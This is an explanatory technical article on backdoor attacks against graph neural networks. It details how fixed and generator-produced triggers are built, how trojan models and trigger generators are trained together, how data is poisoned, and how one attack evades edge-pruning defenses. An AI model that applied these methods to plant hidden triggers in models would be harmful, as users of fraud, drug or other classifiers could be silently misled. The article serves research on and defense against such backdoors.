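# Adaptive and Generator-Produced Triggers in Graph Neural Network Backdoors

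## What is a graph backdoor, and when is its trigger adaptive?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of things (nodes) and the links between them (edges). A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in the network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance when the attacker adds a trigger to the input. The trigger is a small change, usually a few extra or altered nodes and edges. The earliest attacks used the same trigger pattern for every input. Many later attacks compute a new trigger for each input, often with a second neural network called the trigger generator.

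*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a shared model for evaluating drugs. A backdoored model would rate a useless drug as effective whenever the compound contained the attacker's trigger.

### Nodes, neighbors and embeddings

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Each node usually has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are chemical bonds, and the features may encode the type of atom. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features may record which words occur in a paper's abstract.

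A GNN turns these features into an embedding for each node, a vector that reflects both the node and its surroundings. It does so in rounds, one per layer. Dai and colleagues write a single round as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k-1)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after round $k$, $h_v^{(0)}$ is its original feature vector, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbors. AGGREGATE reduces the neighbors' vectors to one, for instance by averaging them, and COMBINE merges the result with the node's own vector. Training adjusts the weights in these functions.

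Suppose a graph has three nodes in a line, A–B–C, with one feature each, and their values are 0, 0 and 9. Each round replaces every node's value with the plain average of itself and its neighbors (a real GNN would also multiply by trained weights). After the first round, A is still 0, B is 3 and C is 4.5. After the second, A is the average of 0 and 3, which is 1.5. C's original value now affects A's, even though no edge connects them. In general, $k$ rounds bring in information from nodes up to $k$ edges away. An attacker who can add a node like C to the network can therefore shift A's embedding without changing A's own features.

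In node classification, a classifier uses each node's embedding to assign it a label, such as "fraudulent" or "honest" for an account in a payment network. In graph classification, the label belongs to a whole graph, such as a molecule that is toxic or harmless, so the network first needs a readout, a function that pools all the node embeddings into one, for example by averaging. The two tasks also differ in what counts as an input. A graph classifier receives separate graphs, and a trigger placed in one does not affect the others. The inputs of a node classifier all belong to the same large graph, and the input for one node is in effect that node plus everything within $k$ edges of it. A trigger attached to one node can therefore affect the predictions for its neighbors as well.

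Node classification also has two settings. In the transductive setting, the unlabeled nodes are already in the graph during training, and only their labels are missing. In the inductive setting, the model must handle nodes or whole graphs that were absent from training. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, points out that deployed systems face the inductive setting because new users and molecules keep arriving, and that a model can do well transductively by memorizing positions in one graph and then fail on new nodes. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, addressed this by training a function that computes an embedding from a node's features and neighborhood, instead of storing a separate embedding for every node. An attacker with a trigger generator likewise has a function rather than a fixed set of triggers,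 and so can make a trigger for a node that joins the graph later.

### Two aims and two ways in

Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, define a successful backdoor by two conditions:

$$\text{GNN}(x_i + \Delta) = y_t, \qquad \text{GNN}(x_i) = y_i$$

The plus sign means inserting the trigger $\Delta$ into the input $x_i$, not ordinary addition. The first condition requires the model to classify triggered inputs as the target class $y_t$, and the second requires it to give clean inputs their correct label $y_i$. No real classifier gets every label right, so in practice researchers require only that the backdoored model be about as accurate on clean inputs as a model without a backdoor.

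Both conditions help distinguish backdoors from other attacks. An attacker who only ruins a model's overall accuracy meets neither. Finding an input change that fools a model the attacker has left alone is an evasion attack, the usual name for tampering with inputs after training. In a backdoor attack, the model has to learn the link between trigger and target class during training.

One way an attacker can create that link is by supplying the model. The attacker trains a GNN whose parameters contain the backdoor, called a trojan model, then releases it on a public repository or delivers it to a customer who outsourced the training. This attacker can choose the loss function, see every parameter, and tune the trigger and model to each other.

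The other way is to poison the data and let the victim train the model. The attacker inserts triggers into a fraction of the training inputs and usually changes their labels to the target class, though some "clean-label" attacks leave the labels unchanged. A model that fits this data well learns to associate the trigger with the target class. The attacker does not modify the model directly and often does not know its architecture, so a trigger that needs tuning must be tuned on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker trains privately. Yang and colleagues call data poisoning the predominant method, but they use the term broadly enough to include attackers who also control training. They also list intermediate cases, such as federated learning, where many parties train one model together and a dishonest participant submits poisoned updates.

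### The fixed trigger of Zhang and colleagues

In June 2020 Zhang and colleagues posted a subgraph attack on graph classification, usually called SBA, that is still the field's baseline. It poisons the training data and needs no knowledge of the victim model's architecture. The attacker chooses the number of nodes in the trigger, its density (the share of possible edges that are present), the random procedure that generates it, and the fraction of training graphs to poison. By default, the trigger had 20% as many nodes as the average graph in the dataset and a density of 0.8, and the attacker poisoned 5% of the training graphs.

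For a five-node trigger, a density of 0.8 means about eight of the ten possible edges. The default method for generating the trigger is the Erdős–Rényi model, which connects each pair of nodes independently with a fixed probability. To insert the trigger, the attacker picks five nodes of a graph at random and replaces the edges among them with the trigger's edges. The attacker gives the poisoned training graphs the target label. After the victim has trained the model, the attacker makes the same replacement in any graph they want classified as the target class.

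This procedure does not depend on the graph that receives the trigger, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can weaken the attack. Triggers from two other random models, which resemble real networks more closely, succeeded less often than Erdős–Rényi triggers. When the team thinned the graphs in a Twitter dataset to various densities, the attack's success rate also dipped where the graphs were as dense as the trigger. They attribute both results to a GNN's difficulty in associating a label with a pattern that looks like the rest of the data. If they are right, a pattern that stands out in one graph may blend into another, which is one reason to adapt the trigger to the graph that receives it.

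Zhang and colleagues called theirs the first backdoor attack on GNNs. Xi and colleagues made the same claim for their Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA), posted that same month, on June 21. GTA trains a trigger generator together with the model. Yang and colleagues list both as seminal.

### Measuring success

Each aim has a metric. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the backdoored model assigns to the target class. The clean accuracy drop is how much accuracy the model loses on untriggered inputs because of the attack.

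Suppose a test set contains 1,000 graphs, of which 600 belong to classes other than the target. A clean model labels 850 of the 1,000 correctly and the backdoored model 840, so the clean accuracy drop is one percentage point. The attacker then inserts the trigger into the 600 graphs, and the backdoored model assigns 540 of them to the target class, giving an ASR of 540/600, or 90%. The calculation excludes the other 400 graphs because they already belong to the target class and could count as successes even if the trigger had no effect. Neither number means much alone. For example, a model that assigns every graph to the target class has an ASR of 100%, but it labels only 400 of the 1,000 graphs correctly, a drop of 45 points that users would notice.

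An ASR should also be compared with a baseline, because a clean model misclassifies some inputs into the target class without any attack. On the Twitter data, Zhang and colleagues reported an ASR of 82%, while clean accuracy fell from 71% to 69%. A clean model put 19% of the graphs from other classes into the target class without the trigger and 24% with it, so most of the 82% came from the backdoor. On their Bitcoin data, the ASR was a similar 78%, but the clean model already put 40% of the untriggered graphs from other classes into the target class.

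### A scale of adaptiveness

A trigger consists of a structure (its nodes and edges) and, if the graph has features, the features of its nodes. An attacker can fix both in advance, or make one or both depend on the input. In the notation above, a fixed attack uses the same $\Delta$ for every $x_i$, while an adaptive attack computes $\Delta_i = g(x_i)$. Two intermediate levels lie between a random pattern and a fully input-specific trigger.

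| Level | Structure | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Random fixed pattern | drawn once at random | drawn once at random |
| Optimized fixed pattern | optimized once, same for every input | optimized once, same for every input |
| Fixed structure, per-input features | same for every input | computed from each input |
| Fully per-input | computed from each input | computed from each input |

SBA belongs in the first row. Its versions for graphs with features also give the trigger nodes random features, according to *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), a paper on defenses.

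*BadGCL* (2026), an attack on graph models that train on one task after another, uses an optimized fixed pattern. Its trigger is a small graph in which every possible edge has an adjustable score and every node has adjustable features. A squashing function turns each score into a value between 0 and 1, so the attacker can improve the edges gradually with the same gradient methods that train neural networks. After this optimization, the attacker keeps only the edges whose value exceeds 0.5. The trigger is learned but not adaptive, because the optimization does not take into account the particular node that will receive it.

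A trigger can have a fixed structure but features that vary with the input. For example, three fake accounts might always link to one another in a triangle, while their profile data imitates whichever account they attach to. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a related family of attacks that adds no nodes or edges and writes the trigger into the attributes of existing nodes. Such a trigger is adaptive if the attacker works out the change separately for each node rather than applying the same one everywhere.

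GTA and UGBA are both fully per-input. UGBA attacks node classification, and its generator builds a trigger to suit each target node. An attacker could also make adaptive triggers by running a separate optimization for every input, but a generator needs heavy computation only during a single training phase, after which each new trigger takes one pass through a small network.

An adaptive trigger depends on the graph it is inserted into, so varying triggers at random does not make them adaptive. Zhang and colleagues drew a new random subgraph for each graph, holding size and density constant, and the ASR on the Twitter dataset was 81%, compared with 82% when they used one subgraph throughout. They suspected that the random subgraphs were so alike that the GNN treated them as one pattern. Yang and colleagues call triggers of this kind "generated-pattern" triggers, but the subgraphs come from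 a random-graph algorithm, not a trained generator. A trained generator could also produce nearly the same output for every input, in which case its nominally adaptive triggers would be fixed in practice.

### The other "adaptive attack"

Security researchers also use "adaptive attack" in a sense unrelated to how triggers vary. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a critique of defenses for image classifiers, reserves the term for an attack built after a defense is fully specified, by an adversary who exploits knowledge of that defense. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) applies this to graphs. In its method, the attacker first determines how a defense works, for example whether it filters out edges that meet certain criteria, and then designs a gradient-based attack to beat it.

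A fixed trigger can be part of an adaptive attack in this sense. Zhang and colleagues observed that if a defender searches for unusually dense subgraphs, the attacker can switch to a sparser pattern and still use it for every input. GTA, by contrast, tailors each trigger to its input, but *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* notes that its generator is optimized only for attack success, with no constraint on detectability. UGBA comes close to being adaptive in both senses. Its generator makes a separate trigger for each node, and Dai and colleagues require the features at the two ends of every trigger edge to have at least a minimum cosine similarity. This constraint is meant to get past edge pruning, a defense that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes.

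## How are a trojan model and a trigger generator trained together?

*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020 preprint; presented at USENIX Security in August 2021) describes an attack called GTA. The attacker takes an already trained GNN, alters its parameters to plant a backdoor, and passes it on. The attacker trains the trigger generator alongside the model. Training one before the other is hard because the best trigger depends on how the model responds to it, and the best parameters depend on which triggers the model will receive.

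### The attacker's problem

Many users download a pretrained GNN instead of training one from scratch. The GNN turns each graph into an embedding, and users add a downstream classifier, often a single layer, that turns the embedding into a label for their own task. They then fine-tune the system, training it a little further on their own data. Xi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the classifier nor the fine-tuning method but has a small set $D$ of labeled graphs from the user's task, by default 1% of the data. The attacker changes the model's parameters but not its architecture, because a user could notice a different architecture by checking the model's specification.

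Let $f$ be the network, $\theta_\circ$ its original parameters and $\theta$ the trojan ones. Let $g_t$ be the trigger, and let $m_{g_t}(G)$ be the graph $G$ after the attacker has inserted the trigger. If $h$ is the user's classifier after fine-tuning and $y_t$ is the target class, the attacker wants

$$h\big(f_\theta(m_{g_t}(G))\big) = y_t, \qquad h\big(f_\theta(G)\big) = h\big(f_{\theta_\circ}(G)\big)$$

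for every graph $G$ in the task. The left equation is the backdoor. Under the right one, a clean graph must get the label that the original model would have led to, even where that label is wrong. Yang and colleagues' definition is slightly different, since it requires the correct label.

The attacker cannot train on these equations directly because both contain the classifier $h$. Xi and colleagues therefore restate both aims in terms of embeddings, which the attacker can compute.

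### Two losses on embeddings

The attacker divides $D$ into $D_{y_t}$, the graphs that belong to the target class, and $D_{\setminus y_t}$, all the others. The attack loss is

$$\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, g_t) = \mathbb{E}_{G \in D_{\setminus y_t},\; G' \in D_{y_t}} \big\| f_\theta(m_{g_t}(G)) - f_\theta(G') \big\|_2$$

and the retention loss is

$$\ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g_t) = \mathbb{E}_{G \in D} \big\| f_\theta(G) - f_{\theta_\circ}(G) \big\|_2$$

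The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the graphs listed beneath it, and the double bars mean the straight-line distance between two embeddings. The attack loss is small when a graph from another class, once it carries the trigger, lands close to clean graphs of the target class. The retention loss is small when the trojan model and the original give each clean graph nearly the same embedding. (The printed formula lists $g_t$ as an argument of the retention loss, although the trigger does not appear on its right-hand side.)

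Suppose the target class has two graphs, with embeddings (4, 0) and (6, 0), and a triggered graph from another class has the embedding (1, 0). The distances are 3 and 5, so the attack loss, which is their average, is 4. A better trigger might move the embedding to (5, 0), reducing the loss to 1. Any classifier that gives the target label to both clean graphs will probably give it to this graph too. For the retention loss, suppose the original model maps a clean graph to (2, 1) and the trojan model maps it to (2, 1.5). The distance for that graph is 0.5, and the loss averages this distance over the clean graphs.

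Xi and colleagues combine the losses in a bilevel problem, an optimization with another optimization inside it:

$$g_t^* = \arg\min_{g_t}\; \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(g_t),\, g_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(g_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g_t)$$

Here $\arg\min$ means the value that makes the loss smallest. The inner problem, on the right, is to find the best model $\theta^*(g_t)$ for a given trigger. The outer problem is to find the trigger with the lowest attack loss when each candidate is evaluated on its own best model. The trigger is therefore like a hyperparameter, such as the number of layers in a network, which an engineer chooses by training a network with each setting and comparing the results. The most direct way to solve the problem would likewise require a complete training run after every small change to the trigger.

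### From a subgraph to its trigger

So far, $g_t$ is one trigger for all graphs. GTA adapts it to each graph with a generator $\phi_\omega$, whose adjustable weights are $\omega$. The generator takes the subgraph $g$ of $G$ that the attacker will overwrite and outputs a trigger with the same number of nodes.

The subgraph first goes through a graph attention network, a type of GNN that can give a node's neighbors different weights. For each node $i$ and neighbor $j$, the network computes a coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ from their features and their positions in the graph. It then sums the neighbors' encodings, weighted by these coefficients, and applies a nonlinear function. This gives each node in $g$ an encoding $z_i$, a vector of $d$ numbers. Since the encodings also draw on nodes around $g$, two identical subgraphs in different surroundings can receive different triggers. The attacker trains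 the attention network on $D$, and its weights are not part of $\omega$.

The encodings determine the trigger's edges. Two nodes $i$ and $j$ are connected in the trigger if their encodings, after multiplication by a learned $d \times d$ matrix $W_c$, point in similar enough directions:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(W_c z_i,\, W_c z_j) \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

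The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a subgraph has three nodes with encodings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and $W_c$ is the identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. Each vector has length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The cosine is 0.8 for nodes 1 and 2, 0.6 for nodes 2 and 3, and 0 for nodes 1 and 3. The trigger therefore has the edges 1–2 and 2–3, whichever edges the subgraph had before. If training then changes $W_c$ so that it halves the second coordinate, the vectors become (1, 0), (0.8, 0.3) and (0, 0.5). The cosine for nodes 2 and 3 drops to about 0.35, and the edge between them disappears.

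The features come from a second learned map,

$$\tilde{X}_i = \sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$$

where $W_f$ is a matrix, $b_f$ a vector, and $\sigma$ a function that keeps the result within a plausible range. In the preprint, Xi and colleagues suggest ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, for data whose features are never negative. For data with features of both signs they suggest a scaled hyperbolic tangent. With ReLU, an identity matrix for $W_f$ and $b_f = (-0.5, 0)$, the three nodes above would receive the features (0.5, 0), (0.3, 0.6) and (0, 1). The weights $\omega$ of the generator are $W_c$, $W_f$ and $b_f$ together.

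The threshold for edges makes training harder. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A slight change in $W_c$ normally moves no cosine across 0.5, so no edge changes and the gradient is zero. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai et al., 2023), which introduced UGBA, handles the same problem by using the binary edges to compute the loss and the underlying continuous values to compute the gradient. For example, a cosine of 0.45 produces no edge. If adding the edge would lower the loss, training raises the cosine a little at each step, and the edge appears once the value reaches 0.5.

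### Where the trigger goes

An attacker could insert a trigger into a graph in an enormous number of ways. Xi and colleagues restrict the mixing function to replacing a subgraph with a trigger that has the same number of nodes. To change the graph's structure as little as possible, they choose the subgraph with the smallest edit distance to the trigger, which is the number of edges the attacker must add or delete to turn one into the other. Features do not affect this choice.

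Suppose the trigger is the path 1–2–3 from the example, and the graph has four nodes, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ form a triangle, and $d$ is connected only to $c$. Putting the trigger on $a$, $b$ and $c$ would require deleting an edge. The nodes $b$, $c$ and $d$ already form a path, so putting the trigger there changes only their features.

This search is slow in a large graph. Even finding an exact copy of a small graph inside a larger one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Xi and colleagues adapt VF2, an established backtracking algorithm for exact matching. VF2 pairs the first trigger node with a node of the graph, then tries to pair the second, and so on, going back a step when it runs out of options. The adapted version allows inexact matches. It records the closest match so far and abandons a partial match as soon as its edit distance is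 no lower than that match's. This can't miss a closer match, because pairing more nodes can only add edits.

The method has a circular dependence because the generator needs the subgraph $g$ to make a trigger, but the mixing function needs the trigger to choose $g$. In the four-node graph, the generator might receive $a$, $b$ and $c$ and produce a path. The search would then move the trigger to $b$, $c$ and $d$. These nodes have different encodings, so the generator might then produce a triangle, which fits best on $a$, $b$ and $c$.

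Xi and colleagues handle this by alternating between updating the generator and relocating the triggers. They start with a random subgraph in each graph, update the generator, produce new triggers, and move each subgraph to the place that best matches its trigger. The next round starts from these new places. Training often converged faster when they repeated the relocation several times, for example five, before updating the generator again. They call this repetition subgraph stabilization. A trigger and its location are consistent once the search returns the same subgraph that the generator started from, but not every graph is guaranteed to reach that point, as the four-node example shows.

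### A gradient that looks one step ahead

Xi and colleagues also approximate the bilevel problem by alternating between training the model for a few steps and updating the trigger. The outer loss contains $\theta^*(g_t)$, the model that would result from training with the trigger, which changes with the trigger. If the attacker treats the current model as fixed when updating the trigger, the gradient leaves out that effect.

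They estimate the effect with a single imaginary training step:

$$\nabla_{g_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(g_t), g_t\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_{g_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta - \xi \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g_t),\; g_t\big)$$

The symbol $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the variable written beneath it, and $\xi$ is the size of the imaginary step. The attacker computes the parameters the model would have after one step, measures the attack loss with those parameters, and calculates how that loss depends on the trigger, including the trigger's influence on the step itself. The model's actual parameters do not change during this calculation.

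A simple example shows the difference, with one number for the model and one for the trigger. Let the inner loss be $(\theta - g)^2/2$, so training pulls the model $\theta$ toward the trigger $g$. Let the outer loss be $(\theta - 1)^2/2$, so the attacker wants the model to reach 1. The outer loss does not contain $g$, so the attacker can affect it only through the model's training. Both $\theta$ and $g$ start at 0, and $\xi = 0.5$.

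With complete training, the model ends up exactly at $g$, so the outer loss becomes $(g-1)^2/2$, whose slope is $g - 1$. At $g = 0$ the exact gradient is −1, so the attacker should increase $g$. With one look-ahead step, the model moves from 0 to $0 - 0.5(0 - g) = 0.5g$. The outer loss becomes $(0.5g - 1)^2/2$, and its slope at $g = 0$ is $0.5 \times (-1) = -0.5$, which has the right sign but half the correct size. If the attacker stops the gradient through $\theta$, treating the model as a constant, the outer loss does not contain $g$ and the gradient is 0, so the trigger stays where it is even though increasing $g$ would reduce the outer loss.

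Two look-ahead steps give −0.75 and three give −0.875, approaching the exact value. In their preprint, Xi and colleagues likewise report that training converged faster with several steps than with one. More steps do not always help. *Betty* (2022), a paper on software for nested optimization problems, compares step counts on neural architecture search, the automatic design of a network's layout. Three steps gave 97.22% accuracy in 28.5 hours, while one step gave 97.39% in 23.6 hours.

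For real models, the gradient comes from the chain rule. Write $\theta' = \theta - \xi \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g_t)$ for the model after the imaginary step. The trigger affects the attack loss directly, because it is part of the input, and also indirectly, through $\theta'$. The look-ahead gradient is the sum of both effects:

$$\nabla_{g_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta', g_t) \;-\; \xi\, \nabla^2_{g_t, \theta}\, \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g_t)\; \nabla_{\theta'} \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta', g_t)$$

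In the first term, $\theta'$ is held constant. The second term contains $\nabla^2_{g_t,\theta}$, a matrix of second derivatives that show how each trigger variable changes the training gradient of each model parameter. In the toy case, the first term is 0, the matrix is the single number −1, and the last factor is also −1. The result is $0 - 0.5 \times (-1) \times (-1) = -0.5$, as before.

This gradient has the same form as the one in *DARTS* (2018), a method for architecture search in which the layout plays the trigger's part and the network's weights play the model's. *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A$^2$M)* (2025) contains the chain-rule derivation for that setting. The matrix would be very large, with one entry for every pair of a trigger variable and a model parameter, but the formula needs only its product with a vector. Call that vector $v = \nabla_{\theta'} \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta',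 g_t)$. DARTS estimates the product by nudging the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along $v$ in both directions and comparing gradients:

$$\nabla^2_{g_t,\theta}\,\ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g_t)\, v \;\approx\; \frac{\nabla_{g_t} \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta + \epsilon v,\, g_t) - \nabla_{g_t} \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta - \epsilon v,\, g_t)}{2\epsilon}$$

The number of operations then grows with the sum of the trigger variables and model parameters instead of their product. For 100 trigger variables and a million parameters, that is roughly a million operations rather than 100 million.

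The exact gradient is much harder to compute because it replaces $\xi$ with the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss for every pair of model parameters. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains that inverting the Hessian is generally infeasible for models with so many parameters. In the toy case, the Hessian is the number 1, so its inverse is also 1, and using $\xi = 0.5$ instead makes the look-ahead gradient half the exact one. *iDARTS* (2021) approximates the exact formula, which comes from the implicit function theorem, instead of relying on a single step.

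The toy case exaggerates how much the indirect term matters for GTA. In the toy case, the trigger had no direct effect on the outer loss. In GTA, the triggered graph passes through the model, so the generator gets a useful gradient even if the attacker ignores the indirect term. That term is zero if the inner loss does not depend on the trigger, as in the printed retention loss. In Xi and colleagues' conference slides, however, the GNN trains on the poisoned set.

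### The training loop

The complete algorithm starts from the pretrained parameters $\theta_\circ$, the data $D$ and the target class. The attacker gives the generator random weights $\omega$, picks a random subgraph $g$ in every graph outside the target class, and then repeats three updates until the results settle:

1. Update the model $\theta$ by gradient descent on the retention loss, with the triggers held fixed.
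2. Update the generator's weights $\omega$ by gradient descent on the attack loss, using the look-ahead gradient.
3. For each graph outside the target class, generate its trigger and move $g$ to the most similar subgraph.

The attacker ends up with a trojan model to release and a trigger generator to keep. Only one of the two is updated at a time, although Yang and colleagues describe them as training concurrently, which is true of the process as a whole.

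Each round of this loop takes only a few gradient steps, so after many rounds $\theta$ may be far from the parameters that thorough training with the current trigger would produce. The generator is then trained against the wrong model. About every 20 iterations, Xi and colleagues correct this by training a model thoroughly for the current trigger and continuing from there. This brings back some of the computation that the approximation was meant to avoid, but only occasionally.

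The attacker can also use a mask to limit how many features a trigger changes. The mask is a vector with a one for each feature to keep and a zero for each feature to replace. For example, if a node has the features (1, 0, 5), the generator proposes (0, 2, 4), and the mask is (1, 1, 0), the node ends up with (1, 0, 4).

A pretrained GNN often comes with a classifier for the task on which its developers trained it, and people may test the two together before they adopt the model. Because the attack has shifted the embeddings, the old classifier no longer fits them, and accuracy on the original task may fall below the level stated in the model's description. As a further step, the attacker can fine-tune that classifier on the pretraining data until it reaches the stated accuracy. Xi and colleagues call this model restoration. It applies only to the classifier that comes with the model, not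 to the one that the user adds later.

### The tradeoff between success and accuracy

In the first update of the loop, the attacker may take several steps on the retention loss for every step on the attack loss. Xi and colleagues call this number the inner-outer optimization ratio, $n_{\text{io}}$. At a ratio of 8, the attacker takes eight steps to bring the trojan model's clean embeddings back toward the original model's before updating the generator again.

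In graph classification, the attack success rate and the clean accuracy drop both fell as the ratio rose. A higher ratio therefore makes the attack less noticeable but also less often successful. GTA was less sensitive to the ratio than its fixed-trigger variants. For a separate test on a publicly available pretrained GNN, with ratios from 1 to 8, the preprint instead reports that success rose with the ratio. It also describes the trends as highly similar to those of the first test, so the reversed wording is probably a mistake.

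### Attacking nodes instead of graphs

GTA also works for node classification, but here it assumes that the attacker has the entire graph $G$ and the classifier as well as the GNN, so the attacker doesn't need to work with embeddings. Let $f_\theta(v; G)$ be the complete system's prediction for node $v$. The attacker replaces a subgraph $g$ with a trigger $g_t$, which turns $G$ into $G \ominus g \oplus g_t$. The attacker wants the system to assign the target class to the unlabeled nodes near the trigger.

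How near depends on the model. If the GNN has $K$ layers, the trigger can reach only nodes within $K$ hops of $g$, a set that Xi and colleagues write as $N_K(g)$. The losses follow this boundary:

$$\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, g_t) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\, \mathbb{E}_{v \in N_K(g)}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(v;\, G \ominus g \oplus g_t),\; y_t\big)$$

$$\ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g_t) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\, \mathbb{E}_{v \in V_U \setminus N_K(g)}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(v;\, G \ominus g \oplus g_t),\; f_{\theta_\circ}(v;\, G)\big)$$

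Here $V_U$ is the set of unlabeled nodes and $\ell$ is a classification loss such as cross-entropy, which is small when a prediction matches its intended label. The attacker wants every prediction inside the neighborhood to be the target class, while the trojan model's predictions elsewhere on the altered graph should match the original model's predictions on the unaltered graph $G$.

The training loop is shorter than for graph classification because the attacker chooses the subgraphs in advance, which removes the search for the best location and the circular dependence. The attacker still alternates between updating the generator and the model, with the same look-ahead gradient.

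Xi and colleagues tested this version on a Bitcoin network, where each node is a transaction, and on a network of Facebook pages. They labeled 20% of the nodes and sampled 100 subgraphs as places for triggers. They measured attack success on all unlabeled nodes within $K$ hops of a trigger, and the accuracy drop on the other unlabeled nodes. The attack success rate was 89.7% on Bitcoin and 69.1% on Facebook. They suggest that the binary features of the Facebook data may partly explain the gap. The goal is also demanding, since a single trigger has to change the predictions for a whole neighborhood of nodes that may have little in common.

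### The simplified code

Xi and colleagues later released *GraphBackdoor*, a lightweight implementation of the graph-classification attack, and invited other researchers to use it for comparisons. It differs from the published method in its losses, trigger placement and generator. The losses use class labels instead of embeddings, which Xi and colleagues say makes the code much simpler and achieves similar results. The code picks a region for the trigger at random and then keeps it, which avoids the slow search. The generator consists of two small networks, one for edges and one for features, and has no attention network. The networks' inputs summarize which nodes lie within two hops of each other and what features those neighbors have.

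The training is also simpler and has no look-ahead step. The code trains each generator network while the GNN stays frozen, then trains the GNN on triggered graphs with the target label and on clean graphs. By default, each generator trains for 20 passes, and the cycle repeats four times for each of three random selections of graphs to poison. An adjustable weight on the clean graphs' loss balances accuracy against attack success, much as $n_{\text{io}}$ does in the paper.

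The code also fails to train the network that generates the edges for two of its three GNN types, the graph convolutional and graph attention networks. It detaches the edge data from the gradient calculation before building the graph, so no gradient reaches that network and its weights keep their initial values. The generated edges still depend on the input, but the attacker has not optimized them. A new attack that outperforms this code as a baseline therefore does not necessarily outperform GTA as described in the paper.

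## How does a generator work when the attacker can only poison the training data?

In Xi and colleagues' attack, the attacker supplies a model that already contains the backdoor. An attacker who can only poison the training data has to train the generator against a surrogate model instead. The backdoor forms later, if the victim's training leads the model to associate the generated triggers with the target class.

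A fixed trigger is fairly easy for the victim's model to associate with the target label because every poisoned example contains the same pattern. A generator makes a different trigger for each poisoned example, and later for each input the attacker wants misclassified. The attack works only if these triggers have enough in common for the model to generalize from the poisoned examples to the later inputs.

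The attacker also has few poisoned examples and can't compensate by adjusting the model. In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai and colleagues ran GTA as a data-poisoning attack on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers. Its attack success rate was 94.8% with 2,400 poisoned nodes but only 37.4% with 80. So besides building a good generator, the attacker has to choose which examples to poison.

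### TRAP: a trigger made of edge changes

*Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (Yang, De Vel and colleagues, 2022) describes TRAP, an attack on graph classification that makes a separate trigger for each graph without a generator network. The attacker computes each trigger from the gradients of a surrogate model, a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN). The trigger is a small number of edge changes, five by default, which can be anywhere in the graph and need not form a particular shape.

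The attacker first trains the surrogate to classify graphs, then randomly picks some graphs from other classes and relabels them as the target class. The surrogate still tends to predict these graphs' true labels, so its loss on the new labels is high. The attacker looks for the edge changes that would reduce this loss the most.

Let $a_{uv}$ be 1 if nodes $u$ and $v$ share an edge and 0 if they do not, and let $\nabla_{uv}$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_{uv}$. The score for changing the pair is

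$$S(u,v) = \nabla_{uv}\,(2a_{uv} - 1)$$

The factor in parentheses is 1 for an existing edge and −1 for a missing one. Deleting an edge lowers $a_{uv}$, which reduces the loss if the gradient is positive. Adding an edge raises $a_{uv}$, which reduces the loss if the gradient is negative. In both cases a high score means a large predicted reduction, so the attacker makes the highest-scoring changes the budget allows.

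Suppose a graph has the edges 1–2 and 2–3, with gradients 0.3 and −0.2, and lacks the edges 1–3 and 1–4, with gradients −0.5 and 0.4. Deleting 1–2 scores 0.3, deleting 2–3 scores −0.2, adding 1–3 scores 0.5 and adding 1–4 scores −0.4. With a budget of two changes, the attacker adds 1–3 and deletes 1–2. The scores are only estimates, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while an edge switches fully between 0 and 1. The attacker also computes them only once per graph, so the scores don't reflect how the first change affects the value of the second.

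Yang, De Vel and colleagues also give a fuller gradient that includes how the graph affects the surrogate's trained parameters, much like the indirect effect that GTA estimates with a one-step lookahead. In their printed algorithm, however, the surrogate finishes training before the attacker computes any gradients.

The poisoned training set consists of untouched graphs with their correct labels and altered graphs with the target label. The experiments used 70% of each dataset for clean training, 20% for clean testing, and 10% for triggers. Half of the triggered graphs went into the training set, so about one training graph in 15 was poisoned, and the other half were used to measure attack success. The attacker has to keep the surrogate because attacking a new graph requires computing the gradients again.

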